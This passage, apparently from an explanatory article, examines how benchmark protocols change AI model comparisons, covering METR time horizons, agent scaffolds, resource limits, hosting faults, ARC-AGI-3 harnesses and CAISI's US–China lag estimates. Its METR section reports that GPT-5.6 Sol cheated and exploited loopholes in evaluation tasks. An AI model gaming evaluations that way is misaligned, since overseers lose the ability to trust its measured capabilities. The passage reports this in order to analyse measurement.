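| Coding (900 questions) | 80% | 75% |
| Law (100 questions) | 40% | 70% |
| Average over all questions | 76% | 74.5% |
| Average of the two categories | 60% | 72.5% |

Model A leads by 1.5 points if every question has equal weight, but Model B leads by 12.5 if every category does. Averaging over questions suits a user whose work resembles the test's mix, but that mix often reflects only which questions were easy to collect. Averaging over categories gives each law question nine times the weight of a coding question, so a few lucky answers in law can noticeably change the total. Anyone with the category scores can calculate both averages, so this is one of the easier mismatches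 to fix.

### One set of runs, two time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reports its results as a length of time instead of an average. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times, and METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

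Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
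| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

In the same runs, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Its 50% horizon is nearly twice as long as Gemini's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Comparing Opus's 50% horizon with Gemini's 80% horizon would create an eightfold gap.

The fitted curve shows how the order can change. It has the form

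odds of success = (T/t)^b

where t is the human completion time, T is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to an 80% chance, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times as long as the 80% horizon. The figures in the table imply that b is about 0.6 for Opus and 0.95 for Gemini. Opus's chances therefore decline more slowly, and the two curves cross at tasks of a little over two hours, where both models succeed about 73% of the time. Gemini has the longer horizon at any reliability above that, and Opus at any below it.

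The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable. Cotra, a METR employee, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

At the length of its 50% horizon, a model may still always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Equal proportional increases in horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with more flexible curves and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

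The definition of success matters even more than the reliability level. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs that break the rules or exploit loopholes as failures. That gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, slightly below Opus 4.6's. According to Metavert, leaving those runs out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task as intended, but a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly.

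How human attempts are scored also affects the horizons. METR usually estimates a task's length from the people who finished it, ignoring those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changes their estimated doubling time by less than 10%. This correction matters more for comparing a METR horizon with one from another group than for comparing two models on METR's own list, since those two horizons are based on the same human times.

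The choice of tasks changes over time too. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same model may therefore have different time horizons on the old and new suites, even at the same reliability level.

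## Agent software, budgets and hosting

Many of the models in the earlier sections only had to write an answer. METR's time horizons come from agents, which work on a computer, and much more can differ between two tests of an agent. A task on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a problem report from a real software project. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the report, some instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a command line.
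2. The model writes a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a container, an isolated workspace with its own share of memory and processor time, and returns the output to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often dozens of times. If the record of the work gets too long, the scaffold drops or summarizes the oldest part.
5. The run ends when the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. The evaluation harness then runs the project's tests on the changed code.

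The model usually runs in a data centre elsewhere, and every request passes through the hosting company's software. If the container runs out of memory or the host returns an empty response, the score drops just as it would if the model couldn't fix the bug.

An agent's score therefore reflects the model, scaffold, tools, budget and machines together. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Epoch AI lists each Terminal-Bench score with both the model and the agent software used, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

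### Scaffolds and tools

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%. It considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on an agent's score, especially for weaker models. If so, the choice of scaffold changes the gap between a strong and a weak model even when both use the same scaffold. The effect also appeared with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose by 10.7 points with the SWE-agent scaffold (Marie, 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*).

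Golev and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects on pass rates, which differed by 0 to 8 points across three scaffolds, mostly within the margin of error. Costs differed by up to 40-fold. These results don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's figures, which are maximums, so a typical change of scaffold may matter much less. The cost difference also matters because scaffolds that perform equally well with unlimited budgets will perform differently under a budget that only the cheaper one can stay within.

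Taking tools away can affect a model's score more than changing the scaffold. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces four benchmarks, including MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without. Prompt design changed scores by 5 to 9 points in the same experiments. Tools help because engineering problems often involve long calculations that a model can run in a program. An engineer who would let o4-mini use tools needs the 74% score, while the 38% is relevant to someone who wants to know what it can do unaided.

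Some benchmarks add other software that can differ between evaluators. In tau-bench, which includes customer-service tasks for a shop, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can noticeably affect the score. An agent that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there, so evaluators maintain lists of blocked sites, and a shorter list gives the agent more chances to cheat.

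The interface between scaffold and model can also affect scores. Many companies imitate OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, so that one program can work with many models, but an imitation may support only some of a model's features. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and the Chat Completions format. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface.

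### Memory, time and money

Anthropic ran the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Container faults, mostly unrelated to the model's ability, were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short excesses.

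Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, under six resource limits. These are three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

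Up to three times the recommended amount, the main effect of extra resources was to prevent crashes. The score hardly rose, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so more than half of that gain must have come from runs that hadn't been crashing. With enough memory, the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests that the tighter limits had prevented.

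Some AI models benefit more than others from generous memory limits. On one task, which requires fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works under generous limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models program the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Giving every model the same limit can therefore still favor some of them, because the limit determines which approach succeeds.

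Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for its other models, though the size varied. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The company also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, but it didn't measure this formally. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until readers know that the setups match. Even that threshold is too low if one evaluator enforces strict limits and another has none, since this difference alone changed the score by 6 points.

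The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but scores from the two versions aren't comparable because 4.0 also fixes some tasks and leaves out those that had become too easy. If a model scored 60% on 100 tasks, removing 20 that it always solved would lower its score to 50%.

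Evaluators can also set a budget in tokens, hours or dollars, and budgets that are equal in one unit are often unequal in another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The fast version can therefore generate 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary one under a time limit, but only half as many under a spending limit.

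Time limits can also change the gap between a fast and a slow model. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. A one-hour limit per task would probably widen this 7-point gap. The wider gap would be useful to a user in a hurry but would overstate Astra's advantage for someone willing to wait.

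### Hosting companies and serving engines

Anyone can download an open model, but many evaluators rent access to one from a hosting company. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Besides the output limits mentioned earlier, some hosts returned empty responses, took longer than ten minutes to answer, or rejected requests because too many had arrived.

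Another fault, harder to notice, occurred when Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, through an intermediary, OpenRouter. The reasoning-effort setting didn't arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator unaware of the fault could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

These problems affect new models most. Hosts served GLM-4.6, then new, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and Epoch AI notes that companies usually fix release bugs over time. The first independent scores for a new open model attract the most attention but are also the most likely to be too low. Comparing it with an older rival, whose hosts have had months to fix their software, can therefore understate the new model's capability.

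Evaluators who run models on their own machines don't need a host, but they still need a serving engine, the program that loads a model's weights and generates its tokens. Pape and colleagues (2026), whose results Verma summarizes, changed the engine but kept the weights, prompts, sampling settings, numerical precision and hardware the same. One reasoning model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K varied by 16.60 points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, shifted by 8.9 points.

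Some of the variation came from the engines' default settings, which an evaluator can correct. The rest came from tiny numerical differences. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and fast engines often reorder calculations to save time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ too.

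Verma found this even within one engine. Changing only the component that computes attention, a central operation in language models, altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses. Many of these changes may not affect the final answer. There is no obvious reason for rounding differences to favour right or wrong answers, so they probably behave mostly like noise. Bad default settings are a bigger problem for comparisons, because they can lower one model's score on every run.

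Readers often can't check for either problem. Pape and colleagues screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

### Two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually well-documented case because ARC Prize eventually tested several models with two scaffolds. It scores the puzzle games by efficiency. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, and a model scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is much better than typical human performance.

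In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters.

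OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games while retaining Sol's reasoning and using compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as many tokens. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official tests leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it had, the official conditions weren't equal for the two companies either.

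OpenAI's result doesn't show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, and with the official software it also scored higher on those than on the private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was only time to test Opus at high effort, not at its maximum. The two scores differ in the games, the scaffold and possibly the effort setting.

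With a more elaborate scaffold, Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write a program that imitates each game, check the program's predictions against past moves, and use it to plan. They used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. But a second try on some games is unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 95%.

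ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released the model in September. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also keeps its reasoning and uses compaction.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the difference between the two scores to the software, but its title overstates the software's role. Similar settings had raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, and Astra beat Sol by a wide margin without them.

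ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol has 7.78% and GPT-6 Astra has 99.95%, a gap of 92 points. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by about 55 points, assuming the harness worked the same way in July and September. The other 37 points or so come from the difference in protocol.

The same problem arose between companies in November. In the table below, the Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article about the results ARC Prize released in December. The other scores come from ARC Prize's list.

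| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the scaffold. It is almost certainly the Provider Adapter, because the score is far above Fable's Standard result and ARC Prize lists adapter scores for the other two models.

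Astra's 100% is 18.8 points above Fable's 81.2%, but when both use the Standard harness, Fable leads by 10.9. Astra's apparent lead is the sum of a capability difference of −10.9 points and a protocol difference of +29.7. In November, Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower Standard score for Fable, 79%, which would make Astra's apparent lead 21 points and Fable's lead on the Standard harness 8.7. The mismatch can distort a comparison with Gemini even more, since Gemini's adapter score is 16 points above Fable's Standard score but its own Standard score is 31 points below Fable's.

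Using the same scaffold for every model removes the false gap but doesn't settle which model is better. With the Provider Adapter, Astra leads Fable by 2.3 points, but all three models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely distinguish them. Their scores span 31 points with the Standard harness, though some of that spread may reflect how well the models write notes for themselves, which is only part of working out an unfamiliar game.

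### The launch tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within about a week at the start of September 2026. Their announcements gave these scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |

The four scores come from separate tests whose setups are partly undisclosed and sometimes quite different. Marie points out that a reader could still conclude from such results that Meta had the best model for agentic coding.

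The tables in the announcements also mix the companies' own results with scores from elsewhere, many of which Marie traced. According to Google's methodology page, competitors' scores are the ones their developers reported, unless otherwise noted. For DeepSWE, both Google and Meta took competitors' scores from a leaderboard run by the company DataCurve. Google used the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and copied Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1. Meta used a mixture of its own tests, official leaderboards and developers' reports, according to its methodology page.

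Marie relied on matching numbers to work out where the scores in OpenAI's table came from. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row has the same four scores as Anthropic's (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), followed by Google's 19.1 for Gemini. Three scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, also match Anthropic's exactly. Independent runs would hardly ever agree to the decimal so many times, so OpenAI very probably took these numbers from another source. That source may not have been Anthropic, since both companies could have used the same leaderboard.

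Some scores for the same model don't match at all:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Marie suggests that the companies may have used different benchmark versions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring rules, but can't tell which. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scores 23.4 points higher in Meta's table and Sol scores 27.1 points higher. A change that affected both models, such as an easier version of the benchmark or a scoring rule with partial credit, could explain this pattern, but a fault that affected only one could not. Meta's scores aren't higher in general, since its OSWorld score for Opus 5 is 7.1 points lower than Anthropic's.

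Opus 5 leads Sol on AutomationBench in both tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and by 3.6 in Meta's. Someone who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus 5's from Anthropic would see Sol ahead by 19.8 points. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is 2.8 points below Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 and 4.3 points above Meta's, so which model appears better depends on whose Opus 5 figure is used.

Marie doesn't object to copying scores in itself. If the protocols are the same, a published score can be better than one measured by a rival developer, who may not know how to get the best out of the model. But a company often tests its new model with the latest scaffold, careful tuning and maximum effort, then compares it with older scores that rivals achieved under less favourable conditions.

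### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best AI systems can do. A tailor-made scaffold makes direct comparisons difficult, and its developers may keep adjusting it until the benchmark score goes up, without making it more useful for other work.

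A common scaffold, like a common prompt, can handicap some models. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex keep it available. Discarding it tests the models in a situation that they weren't trained for and that users of these products don't encounter. Another developer's models may lose less performance when their reasoning is discarded, in which case a rule that looks fair would favor them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but Gemini 4 Argon gained even more from the Provider Adapter than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

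ARC Prize has a reasonable argument for its Standard harness, at least for its own benchmark. The harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions, which would make keeping useful notes part of the ability the benchmark measures. The argument is weaker for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where users mainly want to know whether an agent can fix their software.

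Giving each model its best scaffold raises the same problem as tuning its prompt, because models rarely get equal effort. Dozens of teams may be building software for a popular model, while a new or obscure one may have none. Using the best scaffold also makes comparisons with humans less fair. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for the games, including a maze solver and a program that tracked moving patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

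For ranking models, a common scaffold is usually the better starting point, provided that the evaluator checks that it doesn't badly impair any of them. Sol's score tripled after two settings were changed, a sign that the official software might be impairing it. Testing each model with a second scaffold is a good check. Astra's lead over Sol is too large for the Standard harness alone to explain, but the order of Astra and Fable changes with the scaffold, so anyone claiming that either is better at ARC-AGI-3 has to name the scaffold.

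The main obstacle is cost. With the Standard harness, one full run of Astra cost between about $26,000 and $50,000, depending on the effort setting, and maximum effort was the cheapest. With the Provider Adapter, a run cost between $17,000 and $23,000. An evaluator with $20,000 could have paid for a run at any one of four effort settings with the adapter, but at none with the Standard harness. Testing Astra alone at all six settings with both scaffolds cost about $359,000.

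## Government estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models

Measurement can distort a gap between two countries' models as easily as a gap between two companies' models, and more people act on the gap between countries. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) names "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and recommends building an American alternative.

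In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that V4 Pro, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a gap of three to six months based on reasoning benchmarks, which is two to five months smaller than CAISI's estimate. CAISI thinks DeepSeek's scores imply an even smaller gap, because they put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek reports that in its internal tests of agents, V4 only approaches Claude Opus 4.5, which is about five months older than V4.

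### From task results to an ability score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. A plain average would be misleading when some models have taken harder tests than others. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together:

1. CAISI collects the results of many models on many tasks. For V4's evaluation it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark.
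2. It assumes that the chance of model i solving task j depends only on the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each domain. It then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

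The last column of this table applies the formula to a task that V4 solves half the time.

| Model | Fitted ability (95% interval) | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

The 199-point gap between Opus and V4 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals don't account for the possibility that the scaffold suits one model better, or that a different choice of benchmarks might change the gap.

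### From ability to months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a trend line through each country's frontier models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. Another way to measure the lag is to find an older US model with the same ability. V4's match is GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The same gap in points can correspond to different lags in months because progress is uneven. If GPT-5's ability was close to V4's 800, the US frontier gained about 200 points in the six months up to Opus 4.6, then another 261 in roughly two months up to GPT-5.5. A 200-point deficit could therefore mean a lag of six months or less than two, depending on which period it falls in. CAISI gives no uncertainty interval for its eight-month estimate.

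Other estimates express the gap in benchmark scores rather than months. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, covers an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the US lead had shrunk to 3%, from about 9% in May. The estimate compares scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. A 3% gap in scores could correspond to almost any number of months, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate.

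### Which benchmarks produce the gap

CAISI's published scores show where V4 fell behind Opus 4.6. In the last column below, each lead is multiplied by the benchmark's weight.

| Benchmark | Weight | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Contribution to Opus's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1/5 | 63% | 46% | 3.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 1/5 | 46% | 32% | 2.8 |
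| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 1/10 | 60% | 44% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1/10 | 79% | 74% | 0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1/10 | 91% | 90% | 0.1 |
| FrontierScience | 1/10 | 72% | 74% | −0.2 |
| Three mathematics contests (average) | 1/5 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −0.5 |

The weighted averages are 70.7% for Opus and 63.1% for V4. The first three benchmarks account for Opus's whole lead of about 7.7 points, and the two models are level on the other six. These averages are only a rough guide to the fitted abilities, which also depend on other models' results on older benchmarks.

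DeepSeek's report includes none of those three benchmarks. On the ones it does include, V4 scores higher than Opus on some, such as LiveCodeBench (93.5% to 88.8%), and lower on others, such as Humanity's Last Exam (37.7% to 40.0%). Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of benchmarks and would remain even if both organisations used identical protocols.

Contamination may explain V4's weaker results. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks and PortBench are not public, so a developer is less likely to have trained on them, even by accident. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and it did well on the public mathematics contests even though DeepSeek hadn't reported scores for them. V4 may simply be worse at some kinds of work than others.

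### What protocol can explain

Only two benchmarks appear in both reports:

| Benchmark and model | DeepSeek's report | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro | 90.1% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |

CAISI ran V4 on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out configuration errors. This is a good check for the kinds of hosting fault that Epoch AI found, such as truncated responses. However, GPQA-Diamond needs no tools, so the check doesn't test whether CAISI's agent software handicapped V4.

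On SWE-bench Verified, Opus leads by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's report and by 5 points in CAISI's. Comparing DeepSeek's score for V4 with CAISI's score for Opus would put V4 ahead by 1.6 points. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

DeepSeek and CAISI set different budgets. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps, with up to 512,000 tokens of context, in its own agent software. CAISI used a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent from the evaluation software Inspect, and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full and new input tokens at 23%. All input tokens, including the record that the scaffold resends at each step, count at another 2%. An agent that took 500 steps with an average of 60,000 tokens of context would send 30 million input tokens. The 2%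 charge alone would come to 600,000 weighted tokens, so a run that DeepSeek allowed could exceed CAISI's limit.

CAISI's protocol thus widened Opus's lead on SWE-bench Verified by 4.8 points. The benchmark has a tenth of the weight in the average, so this accounts for about half a point (6%) of Opus's 7.7-point average lead. That estimate is uncertain because V4's score has a standard error of 2.8 points.

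PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond also test agents, but there are no DeepSeek scores on them to compare with CAISI's. If the agent setup also lowered V4's score by 4.8 points relative to Opus on each, protocol would explain 1.9 points in total, or a quarter of the lead. At the US frontier's pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, 1.9 points is about a month and a half of progress, so the lag would fall to six and a half months. The effect could be larger if V4 often ran out of tokens on hard tasks, or close to zero if the SWE-bench difference was mostly due to chance.

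ARC-AGI-2 contributes the most to the gap, but we can't tell from the published evidence how much of the difference on that benchmark comes from the testing protocol and how much from capability. CAISI averages the scores over tasks, which differs from the official method. It scores every model in its table this way, so the averaging doesn't create a mismatch within the table, but it would if V4's 46% were compared with another model's score on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

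DeepSeek's own protocol may have made the gap look smaller. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave V4 at maximum effort a special prompt asking for a rigorous proof, to draw out deeper reasoning. V4 scored 89.8% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, while Opus scored 75.3%. The prompt could account for some of that lead.

### Objections to the eight-month estimate

A sceptic could suspect CAISI, a US agency, of choosing benchmarks that make Chinese models look weak. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. The suite includes six benchmarks on which V4 was competitive, which supports this claim. But a suite chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative. V4's table has only one benchmark each for abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, and together these make up two fifths of the weight. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench's tasks,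 which are kept private so that they stay out of training data.

CAISI's version of item response theory gives each model only one ability, on the assumption that a model that is better at puzzles should also be better at mathematics. V4 and Opus don't fit that pattern. When models have different strengths, each model's fitted ability is a compromise across subjects, and giving mathematics more weight would shorten V4's lag.

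The match with GPT-5 raises a more specific doubt. An earlier evaluation by CAISI (2025), of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, includes GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks that V4 later took:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.9% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |

V4 is ahead on all four. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, in which case the scores aren't comparable. If they are comparable, GPT-5 must have made up the difference elsewhere. The headline figure is hard to check because CAISI's main table for V4 has no column for GPT-5.

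V4's cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted model to predict the results of the rest. This is a reasonable way to save money, but a fifth of the weight then depends partly on the assumption that a single ability explains a model's results on every task.

### A smaller lag for GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of about four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability.

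It would be easy to conclude that China had closed two months of the gap since V4. For that to be true, GLM-5.2 would have to be ahead of V4 by about as much as GPT-5.2 was ahead of GPT-5. Yet CAISI's scores for the two Chinese models are close:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 32% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% |
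| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Three mathematics contests (average) | 97.3% | 96.4% |

Apart from the hacking challenges, chance could explain every difference.

The method had also changed. The July assessment uses 15 benchmarks, which exclude ARC-AGI-2 but include ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Leaving ARC-AGI-2 out of the May scores, and weighting the other four domains equally, cuts Opus's average lead over V4 from 7.7 points to 5.3. Some of the apparent catching up could therefore come from dropping the benchmark that had contributed most to V4's deficit. CAISI also specified that the new trend lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Determining whether the gap narrowed would require fitting both Chinese models with the same benchmarks and comparing each with the US models of its time.

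Much of the protocol stayed the same, including the ReAct agent and the token budgets. CAISI again reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score, and this time it also reproduced the AIME 2026 score. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who didn't use that prompt could have made GLM-5.2 look clearly worse than V4 at mathematics.

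### Estimates for cybersecurity alone

Britain's AI Security Institute offers a partial check on CAISI, using its own tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the leading open models four to seven months behind in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates for individual models depended on the type of task:

| Model | Short tasks testing specific skills | Simulated attacks on whole networks |
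|---|---|---|
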